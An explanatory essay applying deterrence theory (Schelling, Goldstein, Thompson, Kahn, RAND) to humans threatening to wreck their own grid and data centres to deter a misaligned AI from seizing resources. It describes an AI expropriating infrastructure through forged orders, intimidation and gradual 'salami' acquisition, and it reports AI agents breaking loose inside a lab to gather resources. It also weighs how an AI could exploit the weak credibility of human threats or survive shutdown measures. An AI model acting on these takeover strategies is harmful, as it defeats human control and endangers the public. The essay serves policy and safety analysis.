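# Self-destructive threats, doomsday devices and dead-hand systems as deterrents against AI

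## What a self-destructive threat is and when one might be made against AI

A self-destructive threat is one that would badly harm both the threatener and the target if carried out. Most of the theory of such threats dates from the Cold War, when American strategists had to explain how a country could protect anything by threatening a nuclear war that would destroy the country too. The theory is also relevant to AI, because an AI might want things that humans own, and humans who could not win a fight over those things might still be able to ruin them.

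Suppose an AI is misaligned, meaning that it has ended up with goals its developers never intended and would reject. It wants electricity, chips and land. It can buy them with money it earns by designing drugs or writing software. Or it can expropriate them, which means taking them by force or fraud, by breaking into power companies' control systems, forging orders and frightening the people who run the sites. The humans see the danger and announce that they will wreck the power grid and the data centres if the AI seizes anything. Doing so would also harm the humans, because their own hospitals and water pumps run on that grid.

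The seizing, at least, has a reported precedent. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, swarms of AI agents that had broken loose inside OpenAI worked together to acquire resources and internet access.

In this scene the humans threaten the AI to deter it from acting, hoping to make it expect to lose more than it would gain. The economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), focused on threats to do something the threatener would have no reason to do either before the event or after it, such as ramming a car that fails to give way. He distinguished these from what people also call threats in everyday speech, such as a shopkeeper's warning that he will match a rival's price cut, which he would want to do anyway. A threat to wreck one's own grid is of the first kind. Once the AI has seized the grid, blowing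 it up would not return it to the humans and would cut off power to hospitals, so the threat benefits them only through the AI's belief that they would carry it out.

A threat is credible if the target expects the threatener to carry it out when defied. The hardest problem in the subject is whether a threat to wreck one's own economy could ever be credible. The usual remedy is a commitment, a step taken in advance that removes or penalises the option of backing down. Schelling's example is a man who visibly carries explosives that any assault on him would set off, killing both him and the attacker. He may deter assault much better this way than if he kept control over the explosives. Schelling also points out that the more certain the threatener is to act if defied, the less likely he is to have to.

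### Stopping an act and forcing one

Deterrence aims to keep a target from starting something. Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, coined the word "compellence" for forcing a target to do something or to stop what it is already doing. To deter an enemy, a threatener can rig a trip-wire that blows up both sides if the enemy advances, and then wait. The enemy chooses whether the bomb goes off, and if the threat works it never does. To compel, the threatener has to start something and keep it going until the target gives way. The threatener also has to set a deadline and say how much compliance is enough. For example, "stop where you are" is clear, but a demand to "go back" has to specify how far.

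A self-destructive threat is most useful before the AI has taken anything. Humans can threaten something terrible to keep an AI from taking the power grid, because they hope never to carry out the threat. If the AI took the grid last month and they threaten to destroy it unless the AI gives it back, they have to choose the day on which they ruin themselves. Schelling thought that holding up a large bomb and threatening to throw it unless somebody moves works badly, because nobody believes the threat until the bomb is in the air.

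An AI could blur the line between deterrence and compellence by acquiring things gradually. Schelling compares this tactic to a child who, when told not to go in the water, sits on the bank with his feet in, then stands up, then wades. If an AI acquires one substation through a shell company, then another, the humans may never think any single acquisition is worth a catastrophe. By the time they object, they are asking the AI to give things back, which is compellence rather than deterrence.

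A threat also has to leave the target a choice. "One more step and I shoot" deters only if it carries the promise that the speaker won't shoot if the other person stops. In the scene, the AI must believe that if it keeps to honest trade, humans will go on trading with it and leave the grid intact. It may find that promise hard to believe, because humans have an obvious reason to shut down a misaligned AI as soon as they recognise it. An AI that expects to lose everything anyway gains nothing from restraint. Schelling notes that an enemy who believes an attack is coming regardless has more reason to strike, and to strike sooner.

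### Defence, denial and punishment

Strategists distinguish deterrence by denial from deterrence by punishment. Defense Priorities (2025), a foreign-policy think tank, defines denial as trying to convince an adversary that it cannot achieve its objective, and punishment as trying to convince it that the harm it suffers in response will outweigh whatever it gains. Against an AI that wants resources, denial means putting them out of reach or making them worthless, while punishment means leaving the AI worse off than it was before, even if it keeps the resources.

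Destroying a data centre can be denial, punishment or simply self-defence. It is self-defence if the AI is running an attack from inside and humans blow up the building to stop it. It is denial if humans have announced that they will blow up any data centre the AI seizes, so that it would gain only rubble. It is punishment if the AI seizes a port and humans respond by destroying data centres it had been renting lawfully.

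Defence works whether or not the AI knew about the explosives, and probably works better if it did not. Deterrence, whether by denial or punishment, works by influencing the AI's decision, so the AI has to know about the threat beforehand. If humans secretly wire the grid with explosives and then destroy it, they suffer the whole loss without having deterred the AI. Schelling similarly points out that a target who cannot receive messages, or who has obviously cut off communication to avoid a threat, may discourage the threatener from making it.

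Zilincik and Sweijs (2023), in *Beyond deterrence*, define denial more broadly, as frustrating an adversary's military power. They include sabotage done beforehand, such as the Allied commando raids on heavy-water plants that supplied the Nazi nuclear programme. Denial in this sense need not be announced. They also list reasons to prefer denial to punishment. A country can show its denial forces in exercises, but it can't easily show that it is willing to punish after the fact. Denial forces are also still useful for defence if deterrence fails.

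Wrecking a power grid has little of that second advantage, because it defends humans only to the extent that the AI needs the grid to run. That dependence also determines how much the wrecking punishes the AI rather than merely reducing the value of what it could seize.

Suppose the AI would gain 100 units of value by seizing the grid, and it thinks the explosives fail one time in ten. With denial alone, seizure has an expected value of 10, and the AI will try it unless trade would have brought more. If the threat also includes a punishment that takes 50 units from the AI whenever the explosives go off, the expected value falls to 10 minus 45, or −35, and even an AI with no prospect of trade does better by leaving the grid alone. A threat that only destroys what the AI wants therefore has to be very reliable, or come with a decent offer of trade, or both.

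### Which AIs the question concerns

Such threats suit only some AIs. The AI must have goals, or there is nothing to threaten, and it must foresee consequences and adjust to them. Schelling observed that threats often fail to control madmen and small children, and a program that cannot anticipate the future would be even harder to threaten effectively. The outcome must also still be undecided. If humans can switch the AI off without much harm to themselves, they have no need to threaten their own ruin. If the AI is beyond their reach, with its own power supply and factories, they can no longer destroy anything it cares about.

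The philosopher Simon Goldstein sets nearly the same limits in *Will AI and humanity go to war?* (2025). He considers AI systems that have goals in conflict with ours, can reason strategically, and have roughly human-level power. Much weaker systems pose little risk. He leaves out vastly stronger ones because strategic models don't apply to conflicts as unequal as a human stepping on an ant-hill. As the gap in power grows, the harm to the stronger side shrinks towards zero.

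That is a fair reason for setting such systems aside, though it applies a little less well to self-destructive threats than to ordinary war. Ants cannot spoil anything the walker wants, but humans who are hopelessly outmatched in a fight might still be able to blow up the only power stations the AI can use. The ant-hill comparison applies once the AI can disarm the explosives or do without the power stations.

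Goldstein means his analysis to apply whether the target is one superintelligent agent, a swarm of identical weaker ones, or a union or government of different AIs under some agreement, because he considers the structure of the game more important than that of the players.

### Goldstein's bargaining model

Goldstein starts from the premise that most conflicts do not end in war, because war destroys things the two sides could have divided. He uses a standard model from political science that goes back to James Fearon's 1995 work. Two parties, A and B, compete for a pot of resources worth 1. If they fight, A wins with probability *p*, the war destroys a fraction *d* of the pot, and the winner takes the rest. War is therefore worth *p*(1 − *d*) to A and (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) to B.

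In Goldstein's worked example, an AI has a 50% chance (*p*) of winning a war against humanity, and the war destroys 20% (*d*) of the resources. The AI's expected value from war is therefore 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and it prefers war to the status quo only if it now holds less than 0.4 of the resources. War is also worth 0.4 to humanity, so any deal that leaves the AI with between 0.4 and 0.6 is better for both than fighting. (The paper gives the upper limit as (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*), but that is the value of war to humanity, not the AI's share.) If the AI's chance of winning is only 30%, war is worth 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 to humanity, which will want to fight if it holds less than that.

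In these terms, a self-destructive threat is a promise to raise *d*. If *d* rises from 0.2 to 0.9 and the odds of winning stay even, war is worth 0.05 to each side. Any deal that gives the AI between 0.05 and 0.95 is then better for both sides than fighting.

A large *d* makes a deal easier to reach even when the two sides disagree about who would win. Goldstein thinks such disagreement is especially likely between humans and AIs, because AI capabilities are hard to measure, there has been no earlier war of this kind to learn from, and each side has reason to bluff. If each side is 80% sure of victory and *d* is 0.2, each demands at least 0.64 of the pot. Those demands add up to 1.28, so no deal can satisfy both. If *d* is 0.9, each will settle for 0.08. Once war would destroy more than half the pot, some peaceful division is better for both sides than fighting, however overconfident they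 are.

This argument for the threat has two weaknesses. First, Goldstein's *d* is a fact about war that nobody has to choose, but humans who threaten to raise it would have to choose to do so when it would hurt them most. The higher figure belongs in the formula only if the AI believes they would. Second, a higher *d* worsens the humans' alternative to a deal as much as the AI's. An AI that knows war is worth 0.05 to humanity can offer humanity 0.06. The prospect of mutual ruin therefore gives both sides a reason to make a deal, but it doesn't determine who gets the better terms.

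Goldstein himself doubts that the bias towards peace will hold between humans and AIs. He worries that the two sides will disagree about the odds of victory, and that neither will be able to trust the other to keep a bargain. AI systems are likely to grow stronger, perhaps suddenly. If the AI's chance of victory rises from 30% to 70%, humanity's expected value from war drops from 0.56 to 0.24, and the AI can renegotiate any earlier deal on terms worse for humanity. Humans can foresee this and may attack while they are ahead, and the AI, foreseeing that attack, may strike first. He adds that humans limit their wars using conspicuous lines such as coasts and borders, and that AI systems may have no cities, civilians or territory that such lines could mark off. A threat against expropriation needs a line of that kind, because both sides have to recognise when buying and borrowing have become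 taking.

### How this differs from Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang put forward a better-known AI policy proposal that also involves wrecked data centres, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). States would threaten to sabotage any rival's AI project that seemed about to produce superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability in nearly all kinds of thinking. The name echoes the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age, but Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that MAIM relies on preemption, with the saboteur acting before the dangerous system exists, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation after an attack.

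Under MAIM, a state threatens the data centres of a rival government, which has a capital city and a population to worry about. Sabotaging them risks escalation but leaves the state's own infrastructure running. In a self-destructive threat against an AI, humans threaten to destroy things of their own. They would make this threat later, after somebody had built the system and lost control of it, so nobody would need it if MAIM worked perfectly.

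The two share some difficulties. *Refining MAIM*, a single-author essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), classes the scheme as deterrence by denial and expresses doubt that it denies enough. In the tabletop exercises the author had seen, sabotage slowed AI projects but never halted them. The essay argues that to frighten a determined state, MAIM would have to threaten other assets as well as AI projects, which would make it deterrence by punishment and increase the danger of escalation.

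The essay also sets out conditions for successful deterrence that apply almost unchanged to an AI target. The target must be unable to do the forbidden thing without crossing a line that the threatener can monitor and explain clearly. It must weigh harms against benefits, and the threatened harm must exceed the gain. It must also believe that the threatener has the means and the will to act. The MIRI essay identifies the line as the weakest point in MAIM. When humans threaten their own power grid, their will to act is at least as doubtful, because they would be the first to lose power.

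## Why threats to wreck one's own economy are hard to believe

Whether the threat to wreck the grid deters an AI depends on what the AI expects humans to do after a seizure. Game theorists study such questions by backward induction. They start with the last decision in a conflict, work out what whoever makes it would prefer, and use the answer to predict the decision before it.

### Reasoning back from the last move

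The argument against the threat to wreck the grid has five premises:

1. The AI moves first, and humans learn what it has done before they respond.
2. By then the seizure is complete, and wrecking the grid will not bring back what humans have lost.
3. Wrecking the grid costs humans something further.
4. When the time comes, humans do whatever leaves them best off from then on.
5. The AI knows all this.

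Given the first four, humans will leave the grid alone. Given the fifth, the AI expects this and seizes the grid. Even if the humans were sincere when they made the threat, they would now be choosing between a stolen grid that still powered their hospitals and no grid at all.

The threat is credible only if one of the premises is false. Premise 2 is false if the explosions would stop the AI before it finished, though setting them off would then be partly self-defence. Premise 3 is false if humans have nothing left to lose. Premise 4 may be false if people are angry enough, and an automatic device would take the decision away from them.

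The German economist Reinhard Selten turned this reasoning into a formal standard in 1965. Game theorists already had the Nash equilibrium, a set of plans in which no party could do better by changing only its own plan. Suppose the humans plan to wreck the grid if the AI seizes it, and the AI plans not to seize it. Those plans form a Nash equilibrium, because the AI would lose by seizing the grid and the humans lose nothing by holding a plan they never have to use. Selten's standard, subgame perfection, also requires each plan to be the best available at every point the conflict could reach, even points it never reaches. The humans' plan fails because, once the AI had seized the grid, they would do better not to wreck it.

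Nuclear strategists had the same difficulty. *Perfect Deterrence* (Zagare and Kilgour, 2000) recounts that many of them thought the costs of nuclear war made a deliberate one virtually impossible. If so, nobody should have feared a threat to start one deliberately. Zagare and Kilgour consider classical deterrence theory flawed in both logic and evidence, and they examine several proposed ways out of this paradox.

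A threat doesn't become credible just because carrying it out would hurt the target more than the threatener, as the political scientist Branislav Slantchev argues in a set of lecture notes (Slantchev (2014), *National Security Strategy*). Backward induction shows why. At the last move, the threatener chooses between carrying out the threat and holding back by comparing only how each would affect itself. Even if blowing up the grid would harm an AI a thousand times as much as it harmed humans, humans would still hold back if they were better off doing so.

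### Thompson's game of theft and sanctions

Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, applies the method to AI. He imagines a superintelligent AI that gives no weight to human welfare and wants zinc, which humans own. The AI can buy the zinc or steal it. If it steals the zinc, the humans can either do nothing or take it back and impose a sanction, such as a fine, a cap on the AI's electricity and computing, or the loss of its internet access.

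The AI does best if it steals without being sanctioned, worse if it trades, and worst if it steals and is sanctioned. The humans' choice depends on the harm *H* they suffer if they let the theft stand and the cost *C* they bear if they sanction it. If *C* is less than *H*, they will impose the sanction, and the AI, foreseeing this, trades. If *C* is greater than *H*, they will do nothing, so the AI steals.

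Thompson leaves the payoffs as letters. The numbers below are invented to show one case on each side of the line.

| Outcome | AI | Humans, if the sanction is cheap | Humans, if the sanction is ruinous |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI trades | 40 | 50 | 50 |
| AI steals, humans do nothing | 100 | −100 | −100 |
| AI steals, humans sanction | −50 | −30 | −400 |

If the sanction is cheap, perhaps the cancellation of the AI's computing contracts, humans who have lost zinc worth 100 would rather pay 30 than tolerate the theft. The AI therefore expects −50 from stealing and 40 from buying, so it buys. If the sanction is ruinous, perhaps a regional blackout, humans would rather lose 100 than 400. The AI then expects 100 from stealing and 40 from buying, so it steals. Changing the AI's payoff under the ruinous sanction from −50 to −5,000 would not help, because the AI expects humans never to impose it.

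Thompson accepts that humans may sensibly tolerate some theft, much as societies tolerate some crime because perfect enforcement would be too expensive. His benchmark game is also more favorable to humans than the grid scene, because imposing the sanction gets the zinc back, so they suffer *C* instead of *H*. Humans who blow up a stolen grid recover nothing and suffer both. Thompson uses *C* + *H* later in the paper for an AI strong enough to withstand any punishment, and he concludes that sanctioning such an AI is never rational. A self-destructive threat fails for the same reason even against a weaker AI, unless carrying it out prevents some further loss.

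All this assumes that the AI knows what the humans would prefer. In practice it would have to guess, and a doubtful threat can still deter. With the payoffs in the table, an AI that puts the chance of a sanction at *q* expects 100 − 150*q* from stealing, which is worse than the 40 it gets from trade once *q* exceeds 40%. If the sanction would reduce the AI's payoff by 5,000 instead of 150, a chance of just over 1% is enough. But the sanctions that would hurt an AI most, such as destroying the grid, also tend to hurt humans most, so the larger the sanction, the more reason the AI has to think humans will never impose it.

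### How much the wrecking could cost

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), from the research organisation RAND, gives some idea of *C*. It examines what the United States could do on short notice about a dangerous AI that had spread around the world. The paper is about self-defence and deliberately leaves out deterrence, but two of its options, a nuclear electromagnetic pulse and a global internet shutdown, are about as drastic as anything humans could threaten to do to their own infrastructure.

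A nuclear warhead that explodes high above the ground produces an electromagnetic pulse that induces high voltages in wires below. At the usual benchmark for peak strength, 50,000 volts per metre, an antenna one centimetre long would pick up 500 volts, which could destroy small electronic components. A single explosion produces a field near that strength over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Vermeer estimates that it would take 50 to 100 explosions to cover the contiguous United States and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land. The explosions would also have to be spaced out, because the atmosphere needs time to recover between pulses.

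Vermeer doubts this would work. A windowless building with metal siding weakens the field about tenfold, and large computing centres may have walls that shield them well. Power lines are more exposed, so the pulse could black out homes and hospitals while sparing many of the chips the AI runs on. He thinks nobody can know how much damage a pulse would do without setting one off. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for a first strike and retaliate.

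Shutting down the internet would do less physical damage but might be just as hard to achieve. Twelve organisations, nine of them with headquarters in the United States, run the 13 root servers behind the system that turns website names into numerical addresses. If all the root servers stopped working, most look-ups would fail after about a day, but a capable AI could store the numerical addresses and use them directly. The physical connections include more than a thousand exchange points and some 600 undersea cables. Vermeer thinks disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and the main groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, though a good deal would take other routes. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and humans would then have to hunt it down without the internet.

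He does not estimate deaths or financial losses, but he expects an unprepared shutdown to do massive economic harm, since banks, traffic control, emergency services and industrial control systems all depend on the network. He argues that the pulse would make sense only against an AI that threatened the existence of the American government or of humanity, and even then humans would have to be sure that the pulse would not do more harm than the AI. If the AI survived with shielded robots or backed-up copies, humans would have crippled the equipment they needed to fight it.

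These findings weaken the threat because carrying it out would do huge harm to humans and uncertain harm to the AI. An AI that worked through Vermeer's reasoning might therefore doubt both that humans would act and that it would suffer much if they did. Vermeer also remarks that where authorities can identify specific targets, cutting power to a cluster of data centres or a region would probably serve them better than a pulse. That advice is sensible, but it undermines the larger threat. After an AI seized control, humans could choose any response still open to them, and something milder than ruin would nearly always look better.

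### When humans have nothing left to lose

People who expect the AI to kill them or take everything they own, whatever they do, lose nothing by wrecking the grid, so the third premise fails. They are then indifferent between wrecking it and leaving it alone, and either choice is consistent with subgame perfection. But a little anger, or a slim chance of stopping the AI, would be enough to make them prefer wrecking it.

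Suppose humans own 1,000 units of wealth and an AI starts taking it. Wrecking the grid would destroy 60% of whatever humans still hold, with a 5% chance of disabling the AI and recovering everything it took. If the AI has taken a tenth, humans would lose 540 units by wrecking the grid, for an expected gain of 5. If it has taken half, they would lose 300 for an expected gain of 25. The expected gain exceeds the loss only once the AI has taken about 92% of their wealth.

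These figures are invented, but others would give a similar pattern as long as the chance of stopping the AI was small. The exception therefore protects humans much better against extermination than against robbery. An AI that understood this could take nine-tenths of what humans had, and they would still rather keep the rest than destroy it.

The AI might also leave humans something for its own reasons. In another of Thompson's models, an all-powerful AI chooses between taking everything humans have and taxing them, and people who have lost everything produce less afterwards. Suppose taking everything yields 100 this year and 10 in each later year, while taxing yields 40 every year. The AI prefers to tax if it values a unit next year at more than two-thirds of a unit now. Thompson thinks a digital mind with no natural lifespan would probably be that patient, which makes him somewhat optimistic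 about human survival. But it also means that humans would continue to have something to lose, and would still prefer submitting to wrecking their own economy.

The AI could even offer everyone a home, food and a modest income, provided nobody sabotages the grid. This removes the threat only if humans trust the offer. If they expect the AI to later take what they have left, they again have nothing to lose, and they may prefer to sabotage the grid while they still can. The AI's promise therefore has to be credible too, and the AI may have to give humans some lasting security before they will hold back.

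### Taking a little at a time

An AI can also stay below the threshold by acquiring things gradually, like Schelling's wading child. Strategists call this salami tactics, and Slantchev illustrates it with an imaginary Soviet move on Berlin. Moscow sends military advisers to East Germany, then tank brigades to train the East Germans. It stages incidents along the edge of West Berlin, brings in a Red Army division to keep order, and then closes the road into the city. At each step, the Americans can find a reason to decide that this is not the invasion they promised to fight a nuclear war over.

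A threat to wreck the grid is hard to believe when the AI steals only a little at a time. Suppose humans own 1,000 units and would lose nearly 600 by wrecking the grid. If the AI takes 10 units at a time, no single theft is nearly large enough to justify carrying out the threat. Adding up earlier thefts doesn't help, because wrecking the grid would not undo those either.

Humans could reply that they should weigh the losses still to come, not those already suffered. If they were certain that the AI would go on until it had everything, and that wrecking the grid would stop it, they should compare the 600 they would lose by wrecking the grid with the 1,000 they would otherwise lose, and act at the first slice. This argument is sound, but it requires certainty on both points. The AI can cast doubt on the first by stopping for a year, returning a slice, or saying that it only ever wanted the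 one substation. Vermeer's doubts apply to the second, since wrecking the grid might not stop the AI.

The Americans dealt with the problem in Europe by stationing troops in the Soviet army's path. Slantchev explains that there were too few troops to win a land war but enough to keep the Soviets from getting past them with a small or ambiguous attack. An attack large enough to succeed would also have killed tens of thousands of Americans, after which Washington could hardly have stayed out. Humans could try something similar by making sure that nobody could gain control of the grid without a large and obvious act. That is difficult against an AI that gets in through purchases, forged orders and occasional intimidation of managers.

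### Reputation, pledges, hardliners and anger

People carry out threats even when doing so leaves them worse off, and others often believe such threats. There are several familiar ways to make these threats credible, but all of them work less well in a conflict that happens only once.

Reputation is the most familiar reason to carry out a costly threat. A shop that loses money on a price war today may come out ahead by scaring off rivals for years. In 1978 Selten described a problem with this reasoning. He imagined a chain store that faces a new rival in each of 20 towns, one after another. In the last town it has no future rivals to impress, so it won't fight. Everybody knows that, so fighting in the nineteenth town impresses nobody, and so on back to the first. Later economists showed that reputation can still deter rivals if they think there is even a small chance that the store enjoys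 fighting, but only while many towns remain. Humans who have wrecked their economy to punish an AI may have no later contest in which the reputation would help them. They would also start with no record of carrying out such a threat.

Reputation might matter more if humans faced many AIs in turn, or one AI that made many small encroachments. Humans could then punish early offences to discourage later ones, but they would need punishments they could repeat, which rules out wrecking a national grid.

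A public pledge works by making it embarrassing to back down. A president who has promised to defend an ally may lose the next election by failing to do so, which gives the target some reason to believe the promise if voters would want it kept. But if a president had pledged to destroy the power grid should an AI take it, voters would still depend on the grid for heating and water, and many would be relieved to see the pledge broken. Even if they resented it, losing an election is a small penalty compared with the destruction of the economy.

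Humans might instead give the decision to someone who would find it easier to carry out the threat. Slantchev describes how the French considered giving their military control over nuclear weapons, and how others proposed letting the Germans control NATO weapons in Europe, because Germans could more believably promise to use them against invading Russians. He warns that delegation may backfire and that the other side may not believe in it. For instance, a ruler used to absolute power may not accept that Congress constrains a president. An AI could similarly doubt that a general given control of a detonator would use it. His government could dismiss him or order him to stop, and his own family would depend on the same grid. In a one-off conflict, he would also have had no earlier chance to prove himself. If the AI could contact him, it might do better to persuade him not to act than to test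 whether he would.

Anger is the most promising of the four, because an angry person may not stop to weigh the consequences. People will go to trouble and expense to get back at someone who has wronged them, and a target who knows this has reason to be careful. The deterrent effect of American troops in Europe depended partly on anger, since the Soviets had to expect that killing them would enrage the American public.

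Wrecking a national grid takes many people, who would have to stay angry long enough to act despite knowing what it would do to their neighbours. An AI could partly control how angry they became. If it killed nobody, kept the lights on and paid the engineers well, people might complain and sue rather than be willing to die. The threat is therefore most believable against an openly murderous AI, when humans may already have nothing to lose.

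### Switzerland's tunnels

Switzerland threatened to destroy its own assets in the Second World War. The fall of France in June 1940 left it with Germany and its ally Italy as neighbours and no friendly army within reach. The Swiss commander, General Henri Guisan, pulled most of his troops back from the northern plateau into the Alps, around the Gotthard and Simplon railway tunnels. The Swiss planned to blow up both tunnels if they were attacked, according to *The Swiss "War"*, a September 1945 newspaper report in the Papers Past archive. They had also prepared their industries for destruction. They told civilians outside the mountains to stay where they were and warned that troops would use force to keep them out of the mountain stronghold.

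The Germans certainly took the Swiss army in the mountains seriously. According to an account on the military-history site Weapons and Warfare, German planners expected to beat the Swiss in three to six days with nine to twelve divisions, provided the Swiss army did not retreat into the Alps in good order. Once there, it would be nearly impossible to dislodge and could cut the rail routes to the Mediterranean. This is decent evidence that the Germans believed the Swiss could deny them the tunnels, but weaker evidence that they believed the threat to blow them up, since a dug-in army could close a railway without explosives.

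The 1945 report credits the plan with showing Germany that it would certainly lose the chief prize if it invaded. But there are other explanations for why Germany didn't invade. The historian Schäfer, whose work Swissinfo reported, argues that the armistice with France was one of the main reasons, because the Germans had planned to cross Switzerland to reach southern France and no longer needed to. Many Swiss think their country survived by supplying Germany with hard currency. Big Think's *The 'Réduit', Switzerland's Invasion Survival Plan* describes the Alpine redoubt as partly a national myth that grew after the war, and notes that recent critics have called it a capitulation that gave up the cities.

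Still, two things made the threat easier to believe. The Swiss would have been blowing up tunnels that a conqueror was about to take anyway, and the soldiers who would do it were in the mountains, out of the Germans' immediate reach. But most of the soldiers' families would have been under occupation on the plateau, where the Germans could have held them hostage, and losing the tunnels and industries would have destroyed the livelihoods of the whole country.

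### Saudi Arabia's oil fields

We know more about what the other side thought of the Saudi threat, because the American government has since released many of its papers. In October 1973 Arab producers cut off oil to the United States over its support for Israel. The U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on the period records that on 15 November the American defence secretary, James Schlesinger, told the British ambassador it was "no longer obvious to him that the US could not use force". Six days later Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, warned publicly of "countermeasures" if the embargo went on unreasonably.

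The Saudi oil minister, Ahmed Zaki Yamani, answered that the Arabs might then cut production by 80% and destroy the economies of Europe and Japan, as reported in TIME's *Energy*. According to the CIA's *Analysis of Recent Statements by Saudi Arabian Oil Minister Yamani* (1973), the press had exaggerated what Yamani said in Copenhagen, but King Faisal still rebuked him by telephone. Within about a week of making the threat, Yamani was pleading that he had been misquoted.

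Damascus Radio declared that the Arabs would blow up their oil wells if the Americans used force. A 1974 report in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn cited travellers who described a Saudi "operation detonation" for destroying the fields at a moment's notice. Papers Past's *Saudi oil threat* reports that a brother of the Saudi king repeated the threat in an interview in March 1975.

In January 1975 the American ambassador, James Akins, asked Yamani whether the Saudis were preparing to destroy their installations. The U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in Saudi Arabia to the Department of State* records that Yamani laughed and asked whether Akins really expected to be told. Yamani would say only that production would be out for a decade after an invasion. Akins strongly suspected that the preparations were real. In a paper he drafted that spring (Akins, *War for Oil*), he argued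 that oil fields were so easy to destroy and so hard to restore that the talk of invasion had to be a bluff. However, he fiercely opposed an invasion, which gave him a strong motive to believe in the explosives.

The most careful assessment, the Congressional Research Service's *Oil Fields as Military Objectives* (August 1975), found only part of the threat credible. The analysts saw no sign of demolition charges in the Gulf fields, despite public claims that mines were in place, and they pointed out that dissidents could get hold of explosives laid in advance. They also thought that destroying the wells would be self-defeating if the two sides settled quickly, because the wells would take so long to revive. But saboteurs could wreck the pumps, terminals and power supplies without harming the oil itself. The chairman of Aramco, the company that ran the Saudi fields, thought this would take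 a quarter of the world's oil exports off the market for at least two years, though the analysts suspected he was too pessimistic.

The analysts doubted that the Saudis would ruin their own wells, which would have hurt them for a very long time, but took seriously the damage they could more easily have repaired. They concluded that sabotage alone made a successful seizure doubtful, because American paratroops were too few to take every installation at once and ships would arrive too late. Backward induction would also suggest that the threat of lasting damage was the less credible one.

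The Americans never invaded, but they had plenty of other reasons not to. British analysts thought an occupation would have to last ten years and would cause the "total alienation" of the Arabs and much of the Third World, according to The National Interest's *The Time America Almost Invaded OPEC*. The Congressional study also identified Soviet intervention as a risk.

Swiss and Saudi leaders both threatened to destroy something an invader was about to take from them, so they would have lost much less by destroying it than in peacetime. They would mainly have lost income, whereas people who wreck their own power grid soon lose water and hospitals. They also had little reason to worry about recognising when to carry out the threat, because an attack by nine German divisions or American paratroopers is easy to tell apart from an ordinary business deal.

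## Doomsday machines and the removal of choice

A threat to wreck the grid is hard to believe mainly because humans could still change their minds after the AI had taken the grid. A doomsday machine would remove that option, because it causes catastrophic destruction automatically when a stated condition occurs, and no human can stop it. The idea grew out of a simpler threat that left the decision with people, which the physicist Leo Szilard described on American radio in 1950.

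### From Szilard's bomb to Kahn's machine

Szilard and three other scientists discussed the hydrogen bomb, which nobody had yet built, in a broadcast on 26 February 1950. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (1950) printed the conversation in April. Szilard pointed out that a hydrogen bomb releases neutrons, and that most natural elements become radioactive when they absorb them. Somebody could therefore build a suitable element into the bomb, and the explosion would produce radioactive dust that would settle over the whole earth over the following years. He calculated that about 500 tons of heavy hydrogen would be enough to kill everyone.

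He named no element on air, but a note he added to the printed version gives cobalt as an example, and people came to call the weapon a cobalt bomb. By October, The Harvard Crimson (1950) had reported that a physicist named Arnold disagreed that such a bomb could kill everyone.

Szilard thought the weapon mattered because it could make a losing country invincible. He imagined that America was about to win a ten-year war against Russia when the Russians announced that they would kill everybody on earth if the Americans advanced any farther. Another scientist, Harrison Brown, asked whether any nation would do that rather than accept defeat. Szilard said he didn't know, but asked who would risk ignoring the threat.

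Szilard's argument relies on the attacker's doubt. If the loss would be total, even a small chance that the Russians would carry out their threat is a good reason to stop. But the Russians in his scenario would still have to choose to kill themselves along with everyone else, and an attacker who was confident that they wouldn't could keep going.

Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist at the RAND Corporation, imagined a deterrent that would retaliate without anyone choosing to. *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), part of which Air Force Magazine reprinted as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014), describes a $10 billion device whose only function is to destroy all human life. It might sit thousands of feet underground, connected to a computer and to hundreds of sensors all over the United States. If five nuclear bombs exploded over the country, the computer would set it off. The Soviet leader, Nikita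 Khrushchev, would know that ordering an attack meant killing himself and his whole population.

Kahn did not want anyone to build a doomsday machine. He called it an almost caricatured device and used it to clarify what people were asking for when they said they wanted the most effective deterrent. He listed six qualities that a deterrent should have, and the machine does well on most of them. Wohlstetter (2010) includes the list among highlights from Kahn's books in *Herman Kahn*.

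| Quality | How the Doomsday Machine does |
|---|---|
| Frightening | Passes. It would kill the attacker and everyone the attacker cares about. |
| Inexorable | Passes. The computer acts without orders, and an enemy can't easily reach it. |
| Persuasive | Passes. The rule is simple, and nobody's nerve has to hold. |
| Cheap | Passes for a superpower, at $10 billion. |
| Not prone to accident | Passes in Kahn's view, if the programmers make no coding errors. |
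| Controllable | Fails. |

Kahn thought the last failure was enough to rule the machine out. If deterrence fails, he wrote, the device "kills too many people and kills them too automatically". He also rejected giving the trigger to people instead of a computer, because he thought no government would spend billions to give a few individuals the power to end the world. In a passage quoted in Quotewise's *Herman Kahn*, he predicted that the West would prefer "lower quality" systems, which would deter less well but do less harm if they failed. He was surprised by how unanimously people rejected the machine, though it troubled him that more than a few scientists and engineers seemed attracted to it.

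Kahn's judgment that the machine would be safe from accidents seems generous. He allowed that coding errors were an important technical consideration, and five explosions are much easier to detect than most of what humans might want to deter. The low price he estimated also has a drawback. Time's *Science Fy for Doomsday* reported that the physicist W. H. Clark, responding to Kahn's book, thought smaller nations with new nuclear industries could afford something close to a doomsday bomb. Kahn expected America and the Soviet Union not to build one, partly because both were fairly content with what they had, but he worried that a more desperate or ambitious country might gamble everything.

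### A computer that enforces a criminal code

Kahn's basic machine responds only to a nuclear attack. He also described a "Doomsday-in-a-Hurry Machine" for deterring lesser offences, which is closer to a device that would stop an AI from taking property. Its owners would feed its computer information about world affairs and publish a criminal code listing everything the Soviets were not allowed to do. If the computer detected a violation, it would blow up the world.

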